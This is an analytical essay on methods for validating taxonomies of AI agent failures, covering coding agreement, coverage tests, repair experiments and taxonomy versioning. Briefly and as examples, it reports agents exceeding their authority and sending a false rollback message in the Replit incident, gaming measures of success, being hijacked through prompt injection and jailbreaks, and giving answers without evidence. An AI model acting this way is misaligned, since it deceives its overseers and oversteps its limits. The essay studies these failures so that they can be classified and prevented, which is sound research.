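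*Ask Your Advisor* applied MAST and found that 87.5% of primary labels matched exactly. This isn't necessarily worse than 94%, because choosing one of 14 labels is harder than deciding whether each mode is present.

The tutoring study by Cohn and colleagues suggests that checking several models against one another is a poor substitute for using human coders. GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Opus 5 and two human researchers all classified the same 100 student responses. The researchers first worked separately, then settled their 29 disagreements without seeing the models' answers.

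| Comparison in Cohn and colleagues | Kappa |
|---|---|
| The two researchers, before discussion | 0.588 |
| Each model with the researchers' final labels | 0.524 to 0.597 |
| The models' majority vote with the final labels | 0.568 |
| Each pair of models | 0.755 to 0.781 |

The models agreed with one another far more than with the researchers, so someone who saw only the last row might conclude that the labels were sound. Taking a majority vote among the models didn't help, and neither did using a newer Gemini model at its highest reasoning setting, which scored 0.594.

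Where a model disagreed with the final labels, either the model or the researchers could have been wrong. The two researchers who decided those labels had initially disagreed on 29% of the cases. Each model matched the labels about as well as the researchers had first matched each other, so by that standard the models did no worse than a second human coder.

But whatever label the researchers chose, the models' most common error was to diagnose a conceptual gap. The models also declined to diagnose only 9–10% of the responses, compared with 21% for the researchers. One student had correctly worked out two steps of a division when the transcript became unclear and the answer was lost. All three models diagnosed a conceptual gap, but nobody can know from that transcript what the student misunderstood, if anything, so the researchers' judgment was better in this case.

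This tendency would matter a great deal for AI failures, since many logs and press reports lack the information that a category requires.

Zhu and colleagues' automated auditor illustrates another pitfall. They tested it on 400 cases, 20 that it had flagged and 20 that it had not for each of ten failure modes. Three experts judged every case, agreeing with one another at a Fleiss' kappa of 0.631, and their majority view served as the right answer. The auditor agreed with that view at a kappa of 0.730. It raised 48 false alarms and missed only six failures, so it appeared to catch 96.5% of failures.

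In real use, however, the auditor flags some failure modes in only about 5% of cases. Suppose it flags 50 of 1,000 cases for one of these modes, with the same error rates as in the check. In the check, 76% of the 200 cases it flagged were real failures, so about 38 of these 50 would be too. Of the 200 cases it passed, 3% were failures, so it would miss about 28 or 29 among the other 950. It would then catch only about 57% of the failures. This estimate is rough because it applies average error rates to a single mode, and the 3% is based on only six misses. But half the cases in the check were ones the auditor had flagged, which made misses look much rarer than they would be in practice.

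The experts' kappas were 0.720 for factual hallucinations and 0.707 for missing specialist knowledge, both above their average of 0.631. Zhu and colleagues attribute the auditor's weaker results on these two modes to lower agreement among the experts, but the difficulty may lie with the auditor.

A language model can reasonably code cases for a category that people have already shown they can apply consistently. The team should test the model on a fresh random sample, adding extra cases from rare categories and correcting the results for this oversampling. It should compare the model with human coders separately for each category, and check that the model uses "not enough information" about as often as people do. If human coders can't agree on a category, their labels aren't a reliable standard for testing the model, and using the model instead would only hide the disagreement.

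Even a model that passes will make mistakes, but the team can correct for them if it knows the error rates. In the example above, the auditor reports the failure in 5% of cases, while the error rates imply that about 6.7% have it. People therefore need to keep checking random samples of the cases the model flags and of those it doesn't. They should repeat the full test whenever the provider changes the model, because the old error rates may no longer apply.

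## Checking a taxonomy against incidents it was not built from

A coding test shows whether people can sort the cases they are given, but the team running the test chose those cases. To find out whether a taxonomy covers the failures people run into, the team needs cases that arose independently of it. Researchers in hospitals have run this kind of check, and their results give reason to be cautious about relying on an expert's list.

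### What two expert teams missed

In the study by Shebl and colleagues, the two hospital teams, both from the same English trust, had foreseen the type of failure in 13 of 22 reported incidents (59%). The trust's database held 52 incidents involving the two antibiotics, but the researchers excluded those outside the scope of the exercise, such as incidents involving children or dialysis patients.

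With only 22 incidents, the 95% interval for the share of reported incidents the lists cover runs from about 39% to 77%. All but two of the misses were omitted doses, and the other two were drugs prescribed by the wrong route.

The teams may have missed omitted doses because they mapped the steps of the process and asked what could go wrong at each. This method draws attention to steps that people do badly rather than steps they skip. Someone who builds a taxonomy from agents' logs could make the same mistake, because an action that the agent failed to take leaves no entry in the log.

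None of the study's other three tests exposed this gap. In the test of face validity, the researcher confirmed the main steps on the teams' maps, but for steps she couldn't watch, such as blood sampling, she relied on what ward staff told her. In the test of content validity, all three people who replied were consultants, and the missing failures the study quotes from them concern allergies, weight and age. A nurse might have been more likely to think of a missed dose. The test of construct validity examined only the scoring formula, which doesn't affect whether the list is complete.

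Shebl and colleagues also compared the teams' scores with the incident reports. The teams mostly rated severity between 5 and 7 out of 10, while staff who reported incidents rated them as causing minor harm or none. The teams were imagining what a failure could do, whereas the reporters had seen what one did, so the difference isn't necessarily a mistake by the teams. The two sets of probability scores had a correlation of 0.77, but it was not statistically significant. A correlation that high can miss significance only when there are a handful of matched pairs, so the study can't show whether the teams ranked the failures well.

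The incident database was also a poor standard. Shebl and colleagues cite one study in which a reporting system picked up about 6% of the adverse events that reviewers found in patients' records, and another in which voluntary reports identified only 1% of prescribing errors. The 22 incidents may therefore represent hundreds of failures, and they aren't a random sample. An omitted dose may be easier to spot than a miscalculated one because it leaves a gap on the patient's chart. The teams certainly missed omitted doses that did happen, but we can't tell from the database whether these were the most common failure on the wards.

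The same researchers had earlier compared the two teams' lists with each other. Westgard (2012), in *Is Risk Analysis Reliable?*, tabulates the results:

| | Team 1 | Team 2 | In common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | About 50 | About 50 | 17 |
| Causes | 21 | 32 | 10 |
| Recommendations | 26 | 39 | 9 |

The published overlap for failures is 17%, which was calculated by dividing the 17 shared failures by all 100 entries, so each shared failure is counted twice in the total. Of the 83 different failures on the two lists, about 20% were on both. Either way, two teams from the same organisation, with the same task and method, produced mostly different lists. Most taxonomies of AI failures come from a single team. Pooling the lists covers more failures, but the combined 83 still did not include an omitted dose.

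A later comparison at a British cancer centre found a similar gap. In *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, Gilmore and Rowbottom (2021) checked 36 failure modes for lung radiotherapy against 38 incidents that staff had reported over two years. Thirteen of the incidents were not on the list, so the *residual rate*, the share of new cases that fit no category, was 34%.

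Nine of those 13 incidents were delays or problems with appointment times. If the list was meant to cover only errors in planning and delivering radiation, those nine don't belong in the test, and the residual rate falls to about 14% (4 of 29). A team that sets the scope after seeing which incidents don't fit can choose the rate it prefers.

Another of the 13 was a technical fault that produced an undeliverable treatment plan. The list already had a failure mode for a planner who produces an undeliverable plan, so a coder who went by the outcome would have counted the incident as predicted. Gilmore and Rowbottom did not, presumably because the software was at fault, not the planner. Before they start, coders need a rule for incidents that match a listed failure mode in outcome but not in cause.

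After the comparison, Gilmore and Rowbottom added four failure modes to the list, so a test of the longer list would need fresh incidents.

### Running the test on AI failures

A team can adapt the hospital comparison to a taxonomy of AI failures as follows:

1. Freeze the taxonomy. Publish the categories, definitions, scope and rules for difficult cases, with a date.
2. Choose a source of incidents and a period after that date, then take every eligible incident or a random sample. Picking well-known incidents would favour failures that everyone has already thought about.
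3. Remove any category that a reporter or database has attached to the incident, and any comment by the taxonomy's authors.
4. Have at least two outside coders classify the descriptions, under the same rules as in a coding test.
5. Report the residual rate with an interval, and describe every misfit so that readers can judge whether it needs a new category.

Suppose coders examine 100 incidents. Seventy fit a category, 10 fit none, and 20 have descriptions too thin to classify. Among the 80 incidents that coders could classify, the residual rate (the share that fit no category) is 12.5%. The true rate across all 100 could be anywhere from 10%, if all 20 unclear incidents fit a category, to 30%, if none do. A report that gives only the 12.5% omits this range, which is often wider than the confidence interval.

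Vague categories make a low residual rate easy to get. A taxonomy with the single category "the system did something wrong" would have a rate of zero. Catch-all codes such as "other planning problem" also lower the rate, though less, so the team should report how many incidents fit only a catch-all. It can also have the coders classify the same incidents with a rival taxonomy. If both taxonomies leave out 5% of incidents but coders apply the definitions in one far more consistently, the low rate is stronger evidence for that one.

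The residual rate is also different from agreement on new cases, which researchers sometimes report instead. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* describes a test of the MAST taxonomy on two agent systems, Magentic-One and OpenManus, and two sets of tasks, none of which were used to develop it. The kappa was 0.79, so the categories carried over to new systems with little loss of consistency. This doesn't show that MAST covers every failure, which the paper doesn't claim, because annotators can agree on which of the 14 modes are present while a fifteenth kind of failure goes unrecorded.

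A case can be hard to classify even with a complete log. In June 2026, Luan and colleagues had a team of agents work out how often it snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve between 2014 and 2023. The web pages the agents retrieved did not contain the weather observations. In one run the system answered 30% anyway, which counted as correct on the benchmark, although the system said in its output that the figure relied on general historical patterns.

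MAST, published the year before, has a mode for missing or incomplete verification, which plausibly fits because the run had no evidence for its figure. The closest category in the 2024 MIT taxonomy is "lack of capability or robustness". "False or misleading information" fits poorly, since the benchmark accepted the answer and the output disclosed its weak basis. Synthetic Confabulation in *Psychopathia Machinalis* doesn't fit because it requires a falsehood. A coder who goes by the result would find no failure. The taxonomies therefore cover the case only if the team has decided that an unsupported answer counts as a failure even when it happens to be right.

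### Where the incidents come from

No newspaper would report the Chicago run, so it would be very unlikely to appear in either of the best-known public collections of AI incidents. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news story, to the AI Incident Database, and editors decide whether it describes a new incident or belongs with an existing one. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that automatically collects news articles and groups them into events. It separates incidents, which caused harm, from hazards, which plausibly could have.

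Software can process far more articles than human editors can, but it more often misreads them or fails to notice that two describe the same event. A team that uses the OECD monitor should therefore read the articles behind each event before counting it. Both collections depend heavily on journalists, who favour well-known companies, visible harm and stories that are easy to explain. Articles also seldom include the logs or prompts that would establish why a failure happened, such as the Replit agent's false message about the rollback.

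Logs of ordinary use avoid some of these problems. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) analyses 20,574 real sessions between developers and coding agents. It notes that most research on agents' failures uses controlled benchmarks or looks at what happens to the finished code, which leaves out how developers correct agents as they work. These sessions are a promising source of new cases for a taxonomy such as MAST, which was built from benchmark runs.

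| Source | How a case gets in | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Someone submits a report and an editor accepts it | Failures without publicity, and causes |
| OECD monitor | Software finds news articles and groups them | The same, plus events that the software misreads |
| Bug reports on GitHub | A developer notices a fault and writes it up | Failures that don't look like bugs, such as a poor plan |
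| Records of real sessions | A person works with an agent that keeps a log | Failures that the person never notices, if analysts look only at corrections |
| Benchmark runs | Researchers give agents a fixed set of tasks | Failures that those tasks don't provoke |

Reporting bias can make a taxonomy look much more complete than it is. For example, a taxonomy might cover 800 of 1,000 failures. If people report 10% of the covered failures, because they recognise them, but only 2% of the others, the database will contain 80 covered failures and four uncovered ones. About 5% of reported failures would then fall outside the taxonomy, compared with 20% of all failures. The bias gets worse if the reporting form lists the taxonomy's own categories, since people in a hurry will choose the nearest one.

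Reporting a separate residual rate for each source is therefore better than pooling the sources. A taxonomy might miss 3% of incidents reported in the press but 25% of failures in session logs, and an engineer would care about a different figure than a regulator would.

### Estimating what is missing

A residual rate describes only failures that coders have seen. Statisticians have methods for estimating how many kinds of failure remain unseen. Several come from ecology, where researchers estimate how many species live in a forest without catching them all.

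One method, called *capture-recapture*, compares two independent lists. Suppose one team lists 30 kinds of failure, another lists 25, and 15 appear on both. The first team found 15 of the second team's 25, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all the failures that exist, its 30 failures imply a total of 30/0.6, or 50:

total ≈ (30 × 25) / 15 = 50.

Together the teams listed 40 different failures, so about ten are missing.

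The method assumes that a failure on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. This is rarely true of lists made by experts. Suppose there are 80 kinds of failure, but nobody in the field has thought about 30 of them. Both teams then draw from the other 50, so the estimate is still 50 and leaves out the 30 that neither team could have listed. Comparing the AI Incident Database with the OECD monitor would have the same weakness, because a failure that journalists ignore will usually be absent from both.

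The two hospital lists, with about 50 failures each and 17 in common, give an estimated total of about 147 failures. The teams had listed 83 between them, so about 64 would be missing. Colleagues in one trust probably think alike, which increases the overlap and makes 147 too low. But the teams may also have described the same failure in different words, which would reduce the overlap and make the estimate too high. The estimate also doesn't show which failures are missing or how much they matter. An omitted dose is only one of the perhaps 64 missing failures, but it accounted for seven of the 22 incidents.

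Another method needs only one collection of incidents. I. J. Good published it in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. Suppose coders sort 200 incidents into types, adding new types as needed, and 14 types appear only once. The chance that the next incident will be of a new type is then about

14 / 200 = 7%.

To see why, we can remove any one of the 200 incidents from the collection and treat it as the next to arrive. Its type would be new only if no other incident shared it, which is true of 14 of the 200.

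The 7% estimate assumes that the next incident comes from the same source and under the same conditions as the first 200. If companies start giving agents access to payment systems, failures could appear that no one could have predicted from the old incidents. The estimate also leaves out any type of failure that never reaches the database. It depends, too, on how finely coders divide the types, because narrower definitions produce more types with only one example.

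New broad categories stop appearing sooner than new narrow ones, as you would expect. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports that its high-level categories stabilised relatively quickly as its developers analysed more material. This helps in deciding when to stop reading logs, but it doesn't show whether the narrower categories beneath them are complete. The paper describes the taxonomy as a foundation that others should extend and validate with agents in real deployments.

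If coders find no misfits, a team can still calculate an upper limit on the true misfit rate. If that rate were 5%, the chance of seeing no misfits in 60 new cases would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. A team that sees none in 60 therefore can't rule out a rate just under 5% with the usual 95% confidence. Three divided by the number of cases approximates the upper limit.

In the medical study by Zhu and colleagues, coders found nothing outside the ten failure modes in 360 new logs, so by this rule the residual rate could be as high as about 0.8%. Li and colleagues had one misfit among 69 new failures, so their residual rate could be as high as about 8%.

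Both limits assume that the cases are independent. The 360 logs came from only six agent systems, and the 69 failures from 12 papers. In the extreme case where 60 cases come from 12 products and each product always fails in the same way, there are effectively only 12 cases, and the upper limit rises from 5% to 22%. The limits also apply only to the population the cases came from. Sixty more logs from the same systems would lower the upper limit without making it any more likely that the taxonomy covers a different system.

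### Testing whether a category is real

A taxonomy could cover every incident and still have categories that lump unrelated failures together. To test whether a category describes one real phenomenon, researchers have to intervene. They can try to produce the failure on purpose, check whether it becomes more or less common when the definition implies it should, and see whether a fix for that category reduces it.

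MAST has a mode for agents that are unaware of when to stop. If the name is accurate, removing the stopping rule from an agent's instructions should make this failure more common, and restoring the rule should make it rarer. Removing the rule should have much less effect on a mode such as withholding information from another agent. If both failures become more common, the two categories may describe the same problem, or the change may have made the whole system worse.

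The experiment needs many runs because agents behave inconsistently from one run to the next. Luan and colleagues set their model's *temperature*, which controls the randomness of its word choice, to zero. When they reran 536 failed tasks from the start, the same failure still recurred in only 68% of attempts, and in all three attempts for 41% of the tasks. The figures rose to 81% and 52% when they gave the system its recorded history up to the step where it had gone wrong and let it continue from there.

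Researchers need about 200 runs with the change and 200 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in a failure's rate from 20% to 10%. For a drop from 2% to 1%, they need about 2,300 of each. Testing rare categories therefore takes many more runs, unless researchers can find conditions that make the failure common.

Producing a failure on purpose doesn't prove that it happens without prompting, since an agent told to lie may only be following instructions. A stronger experiment keeps the agent's instructions the same and changes its circumstances, such as what it knows or what it gains from a false report.

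Predictions about *where* a failure will occur are also useful tests, but many taxonomies don't make any. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* argues that a practitioner can't tell from a system's architecture which of MAST's 14 failure modes to expect. A taxonomy needs to make such predictions if its categories are supposed to be mechanisms rather than symptoms, because a mechanism should operate more in some systems than in others.

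Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4*, notes that systems with explicit verifiers, MetaGPT and ChatDev, had fewer failures. This is suggestive evidence for MAST, since we would expect it if poor verification is a real cause of failure. But the MAST team tested both systems on one set of programming tasks and most of the others on different benchmarks, and the MAST paper warns that the failure rates aren't directly comparable. A fairer test would run one system on the same tasks with and without a verifier.

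The MAST team's bolder prediction is that better language models alone won't eliminate the failures, because many of them come from how people organise the agents. Researchers could test this by putting a newer model into an old system and changing nothing else. If coordination failures fell as fast as reasoning failures, the distinction between a badly organised team and a weak agent would look less important than MAST's structure suggests.

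### What repair experiments found

If a category describes a real cause, engineers who remove that cause should see fewer failures of that kind, but few people check whether they do. Hospital staff have used failure mode and effects analysis for decades, yet *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* (Färlin‐Helin, Narsakka and colleagues, 2026) notes that studies usually recommend corrective actions but seldom report that failures fell.

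The MAST team tried repairs, with its best-known result on ChatDev, where agents play the roles of people in a software company. The team rewrote the prompts that define each agent's role, and also tried changing the structure so that work could loop back to an earlier agent. It reported an improvement of 15.6%, but concluded that simple fixes are still not enough to make such systems reliable.

This is evidence that the taxonomy can point engineers towards something worth changing, but it is weaker evidence for any particular category. Meiklejohn credits the 15.6% to a check of the work against its high-level objective, which sounds like a remedy for poor verification, whereas rewriting the roles sounds like a remedy for poor specification. A change that sends work back for further review could affect both. An overall success rate doesn't show which kind of failure became less common, so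 we need to know how often each failure mode occurred before and after each change. The MAST team produced these breakdowns with its automated annotator.

Percentages of failures can mislead in such breakdowns. Suppose 100 runs produce 100 failures, 40 of them repetition and 60 of other kinds. If a fix only halves the repetition, repetition falls from 40% of failures to 25%, and the other kinds rise from 60% to 75%, although their number hasn't changed. Researchers should count failures per run instead. They should also expect some real increases in other kinds of failure, since an agent that no longer gets stuck at the third step can go on to fail at the tenth.

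Luan and colleagues repeated 54 successful runs three times each without changing anything. Of the 162 new attempts, 85 failed, and 39 of the 54 tasks failed at least once. Because results vary this much by chance, if an engineer changes a prompt and a failed task succeeds when rerun, that is very weak evidence that the change fixed the problem.

They then compared several ways of repairing the 536 failures:

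| Method | Attempts allowed | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Start again, with no advice | 3 | 6.90% |
| Start again after reflecting on the failed answer | 3 | 4.29% |
| Start again with a critic's advice | 3 | 3.73% |
| Replay to a random step, with general advice | 1 | 3.73% |
| Replay to the last step, with general advice | 1 | 1.31% |
| Replay to a suspicious step, with advice about its symptoms | 1 | 20.15% |

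General advice did no better than trying again. The last method used rules and a language model to look for a step that showed one of the four symptoms Luan and colleagues had adapted from MAST. The agent system then replayed its recorded history up to that step and received an instruction that named the symptoms and the evidence for them. This method repaired 108 failures, compared with 37 for three fresh starts, and did best in all three agent systems.

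The result suggests that the symptoms help find where a run went wrong, but it doesn't yet show that the four categories are the right ones. The successful method differed from the random one in both the choice of step and the advice, and Luan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the two effects. Researchers could test this by replaying to the same suspicious step but giving advice for the wrong category, such as telling an agent that has broken a rule to stop repeating itself. If this worked just as well, the detector would be finding good places to intervene, but the category names would be adding nothing.

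The measure of success is also indirect. Luan and colleagues counted a failure as repaired when the benchmark marked the new answer as correct, and it marked the unsupported 30% for Chicago as correct. To test a category, someone has to read the new run and check that the symptom has gone. It would also help to use the method on runs that were going well, because successful runs proved fragile and an intervention that repairs one failure in five might also spoil some successes.

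Luan and colleagues call their categories symptoms, not causes. This is reasonable for a taxonomy, since a symptom such as a fever is worth recording whatever caused it. An author who claims more, for example that a category is a distinct mechanism, needs an experiment in which a fix aimed at that mechanism works and other fixes of similar strength do not.

### Failures that have never occurred

A category such as an AI that discards human constraints as obsolete has no incidents to code, but some tests are still possible. Coders can classify written scenarios, which shows whether the definition is clear enough to recognise a case if one arises. Researchers can also break the failure into the conditions it would require and look for each one in existing systems. An agent would have to notice that a constraint conflicts with its task, be able to get round it, and do so without being told to.

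Simulations can also produce events that nobody has seen in deployment. Tang and colleagues studied crashes and other upheavals among simulated agents, and tested whether the agents that contribute most to the risk are also the most unstable. The average correlation was between 0.68 and 0.85 in the simulated economy, depending on the language model, but ranged from −0.13 to 0.65 in the simulated social network. Someone who had defined a category of "unstable agents that cause collapses" from the economy would have learned that the pattern does not carry over reliably, without waiting for a real collapse.

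A simulation can show that an idea is incoherent or that its supposed cause has no effect in that setting, but not how often the failure will happen outside the simulation or that the real version will resemble the simulated one. Negative results have a similar limit. If researchers try 10,000 times to make current agents discard a constraint and never succeed, they can put the rate for those agents, under those conditions, below about 0.03%. That bound doesn't apply to the more capable systems the category is about, because none were tested.

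## Deciding which categories to keep, change or mark as disputed

A category can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. Averaging the results would be a mistake, because each test checks a different claim. The team has to identify which claim failed and decide whether the category's intended users need that claim to be true.

### Four categories with conflicting results

Suppose a team has tested a taxonomy of failures by AI agents that handle email, spreadsheets and bookings. Twenty experts voted on each category, and two outside coders classified 200 logs.

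| Category | Recorded cases | Experts who would keep it | Kappa | Experiments | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malformed tool call | 140 | 19 of 20 | 0.88 | A format check prevents most cases | Keep |
| Failure to ask for help | 30 | 18 of 20 | 0.24 | None | Redefine |
| Repeating a finished step | 90 | 17 of 20 | 0.86 | Two different fixes each stop about half the cases | Split, if coders can tell the halves apart |
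| Discarding constraints as obsolete | 0 | 10 of 20, with 9 against | No cases to code | None | Mark as disputed |

Keeping "malformed tool call" as a category is an easy decision. These calls may have several causes, but people can count them and add a format check without knowing the causes.

The experts and the coders can both be right about "failure to ask for help", because the failure matters but its definition, "acts without asking when it should have asked", leaves each coder to decide when an agent should ask. Before rewriting the definition, the team should check how the coders differed. If one of them often chose "not enough information", the logs are missing information needed to apply the definition, and rewording it won't help.

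If the word "should" is the problem, the team could limit the category to agents that take an irreversible step when the log shows that a required detail is missing. This excludes an agent that guesses how formal to make an email, so the panel has to confirm that the narrower category still covers what it intended. The coders then need to test it on fresh logs. If kappa is still low after two or three attempts, the team should stop counting these failures and keep the category only as a hazard.

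Coders easily recognise "repeating a finished step", but the category combines two mechanisms. Some agents repeat a step because the record of it has dropped out of their context, and they stop when the record is restored. Others have the record but no clear rule for when to stop. The team should split the category if the logs show what was in the agent's context at each step. Otherwise, coders couldn't reliably tell the two causes apart, and the team would do better to keep the symptom as the category and record the cause in a separate field that allows "unknown".

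Deleting "discarding constraints as obsolete" would treat a lack of evidence as evidence against it, while keeping it unmarked would give it the same standing as a category with 140 cases. A "disputed" label avoids both mistakes if the team prints each side's reasons next to it, the observations that would change their minds, and a review date. Without a date, a category can stay disputed permanently because nobody wants to fix it. The label also suits only some disagreements. For example, if the nine opponents object to the wording, the team should rewrite the definition.

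### How the intended use changes the decision

The same results can justify different decisions for different users:

| Category | Incident reporting | Hazard search | Regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malformed tool call | Keep | Keep | Keep, if it does enough harm to regulate |
| Failure to ask for help | Leave off the form until coders can apply it | Keep as it is | Wait for the narrower definition |
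| Repeating a finished step | Keep whole, with a field for the cause | Split, so that people look for both causes | Keep whole, since a rule can apply whatever the cause |
| Discarding constraints as obsolete | Leave off, but let people describe unlisted failures | Keep | Attach no penalties, but perhaps require companies to look for it |

Reliable coding matters most for incident reports, because people compare their totals. If reports of "failure to ask for help" double from one year to the next, the cause may be a new coder who applies the category more broadly.

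In a hazard search, a team goes through the categories before launch and asks whether each failure could happen. Overlapping categories add a few minutes of reading about the same hazard twice, but a missing category can mean that nobody thinks of a failure until it happens. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) describes its taxonomy as "a threat modeling tool, not a compliance checklist", which is a useful warning to anyone considering writing it into a contract.

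A regulator needs boundaries that companies can apply in advance. *How to Dogfood Your AI Chat Agent* (2026), which describes a way to test chat agents on simulated users, has a category for responses that take longer than 25 seconds. That limit is easy to apply, but a company could fairly ask why it isn't 20 or 30, and a clear definition doesn't answer that. The regulator therefore also needs a legitimate process. Even when raters agree closely on how to apply a category, as measured by kappa, the companies that a rule binds and the people it protects should be able to see the proposal, object to it and get a reasoned reply.

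Engineers repairing a single system need a different kind of taxonomy. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) presents AdaMAST, which generates a new taxonomy for each system from its logs. It sorts failures by where an engineer would intervene: in the software around the agents, in an agent's role, or in the knowledge supplied for the task. The paper rejects the idea that there is a true taxonomy to discover. This approach suits repairs, but categories made for one system are a poor basis for comparing it with another.

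### What stopping criteria measure

Researchers in information systems, who study how organisations use computers, have a widely used procedure for deciding when a taxonomy is finished. Nickerson, Varshney and Muntermann (2013), in *A method for taxonomy development and its application in information systems*, tell designers to start from the taxonomy's purpose and users. The designers then work in rounds, going from cases to categories or from concepts to cases, until the taxonomy meets a set of ending conditions. Nine of these are objective, counting the requirement that the result meet their definition of a taxonomy, and five call for judgement. The main ones concern different things:

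| Ending condition | What it concerns |
|---|---|
| No category or combination of categories appears twice | Form |
| Nobody added, merged or split a category in the last round | Form: the taxonomy has stopped changing |
| The taxonomy is concise and easy to extend | Form |
| The designers have examined every case or a representative sample | Evidence: how much of it they have looked at |
| Every category contains at least one case | Evidence: such cases exist, if the designers classified them correctly |
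| Every known case fits somewhere | Evidence: coverage of known cases |
| The categories explain something about the cases | Partly truth, but the designers are the judges |

Designers can satisfy the conditions on form through desk work alone. *A Failure Mode Taxonomy and Severity Model for Ethereum Smart Contracts* (2026), which classifies failures of programs that run on a blockchain, uses three ending conditions of its own. It reports that the remaining objective conditions hold "by construction" or because the taxonomy was stable in its fifth round.

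A stable set of categories is only weak evidence that a taxonomy is complete or that all its categories belong. The taxonomy in *How to Dogfood Your AI Chat Agent* grew from five categories to ten. Its developers stopped after reviewing about 200 failures, when the last eight test runs had produced no new category. Even if each run had a 30% chance of producing a new category, eight in a row would produce none about 6% of the time. This stopping rule also doesn't test whether the existing categories belong. One of the ten is for simulated users who act out of character, which is a fault in the test rather than in the chat agent.

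None of the conditions requires an experiment on causes. Nickerson and colleagues want useful taxonomies, and say that "best" or "correct" ones can't be defined. They regard a taxonomy as conceptual knowledge, which has no truth value but can contribute to theories that have one. In *Towards the Development of a Taxonomic Theory*, Varshney, Nickerson and Muntermann (2015) add that a taxonomy must meet further conditions before it can lead to a theory.

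This position is sensible for a taxonomy of mobile apps, the example in the 2013 paper. It is harder to defend for failure modes, because a category such as "strategic deception" implies a factual claim and can lead engineers to the wrong fix if that claim is false. A taxonomy could meet every condition and still contain a category that rests on a false claim.

Requiring every category to contain a case works poorly for failures that people hope to prevent. Under Nickerson and colleagues' rule, the team with the office agents would have to find a case of "discarding constraints as obsolete" or remove the category. *An Update for Taxonomy Designers* (Kundisch, Muntermann and colleagues, 2022) relaxes the rule by accepting an empty category if the designers derived it from concepts and say clearly that it is empty. That is better for hazards, but it doesn't limit how many imaginary failures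 a list can hold. Requiring a credible argument and a review date for each one would help.

Kundisch and colleagues also ask separately whether something is a taxonomy at all, whether it is applicable, and whether it is useful. The designers can answer the first two questions as they work, but they need feedback from potential users of the completed taxonomy to answer the third. For this evaluation, Kundisch and colleagues recommend choosing a method, a criterion and a threshold, and using new cases and people who didn't help build the taxonomy.

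Kundisch and colleagues found that of 164 articles on taxonomies in information systems, only 56 evaluated one, most often by illustrating it with real examples. Of the 160 that built a taxonomy, only 48% reported their ending conditions clearly, and co-authors often simply agreed among themselves that they had met the subjective ones. *Reference-Free Evaluation of Taxonomies* (2025) reproduces a later list of criteria, compiled by Unterkalmsteiner and Abdeen, that includes consistent classification by different coders, which co-authors can't establish just by agreeing among themselves.

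### What should trigger a new test

A validation applies to one version of a taxonomy and to the systems in use at the time. At least three developments should prompt a new test.

A taxonomy may need new categories when a new kind of system appears. Microsoft published the first version of its taxonomy of agent failures in April 2025 and the second in June 2026. In between, agents that operate a computer through its screen went from research into production. These agents can obey text that a person wouldn't notice in an image, and the first version had no category for this. The second version added one, along with six others.

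The first version of Microsoft's taxonomy was largely predictive, and the company says that a year of test attacks on deployed agents confirmed some of the predictions and "falsified others". Its announcement doesn't identify the failed predictions or name any category that the team removed. A list of failed predictions and any removed categories would be as useful to readers as the list of additions.

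**The residual rate rises.** Suppose 5% of incidents fitted no category in the original test, and coders now classify 200 incidents every quarter. If the rate hasn't changed, they should expect about ten misfits a quarter, and will see 16 or more in only about 4% of quarters. A team that retests whenever the number reaches 16 would have a false alarm roughly once every six years.

When coders stop using a category, engineers may have fixed the failure, or coders may be putting its cases in a newer category or have given up on its difficult definition. To find out, the team can mix some old cases from the category into the new logs. If coders still assign those cases to it, the failure has probably become rarer.

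### How Cisco revised its taxonomy

The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) introduced a taxonomy of threats to AI systems and harm from those systems. About nine months later, Cisco's *Evolving With Agentic Risk* announced a second version with two main changes.

The first version had separate top-level categories for prompt injection, where an attacker plants instructions in what a model reads, and jailbreaks, where someone gets a model to ignore its restrictions. Cisco's team merged them under "Goal Hijacking" because it found the distinction hard to apply. It expects five researchers classifying the hardest attacks to disagree, although it reports no test of agreement between coders. The subcategories still record where the input came from and which defences apply. Like the office team's field for causes, this keeps the detail without making coders draw a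 difficult distinction at the top level.

The other change was a new category, "Agentic Autonomy Failures", for agents that exceed their authority, drift from their goal or game the measure of success without any identifiable outside instruction. Cisco's example of exceeding authority is an unnamed coding agent whose case matches the Replit incident. The explanation for this label includes the exceeded authority and the ignored freeze but not the false message about the rollback, so anyone who counted incidents by this label alone would miss the false message.

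The revision also creates a boundary that may be hard to apply. If an agent adopts a new goal on its own, the case is "Goal Drift", but if the goal came from a poisoned document, it is "Goal Hijacking". A coder whose log omits the document will wrongly choose "Goal Drift". Cisco's detailed specifications for its categories include examples on both sides of each boundary, but they can't prevent this error.

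Microsoft's second version also added a "Goal Hijacking" category, with a narrower meaning than Cisco's. It covers instructions that look like part of a legitimate task and redirect the agent without fully compromising it. A regulator who added the two companies' totals for "Goal Hijacking" would be combining different things.

### Keeping old data comparable

In the first version of Cisco's taxonomy, the code OB-002 meant "Jailbreak". In the second, it means "Agentic Autonomy Failures". A researcher who searched several years of records for OB-002 would mix attacks by outsiders with failures that had no attacker. The World Health Organization's classification of diseases avoids this problem by giving each concept a permanent identifier, even though its name can vary by language, according to *Overview of ICD-11 architecture and structure*. A taxonomy of AI failures should likewise retire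 old codes and never reuse them.

Each label and each published total also needs a version number. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) puts the database at over 1,700 risks in one place and over 1,600 in another, apparently in wording left over from the previous version.

The team should publish a table that matches old categories to new ones. If it merges two categories, it can combine their records, counting any case that had both labels only once. Splitting a category is harder because the old label doesn't show which new category each case belongs in. Suppose the office team has 1,000 old cases of "repeating a finished step". It could recode a random 100 of them and, if 60 involve a lost record, estimate that about 600 of the 1,000 do. With a sample of 100, the true number could be anywhere from about 500 to 700. The team can recode old cases only if it has kept the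 original logs.

New categories cause a similar problem. A count of zero for the years before a category existed means nobody was looking for it, so the table should leave those years blank.

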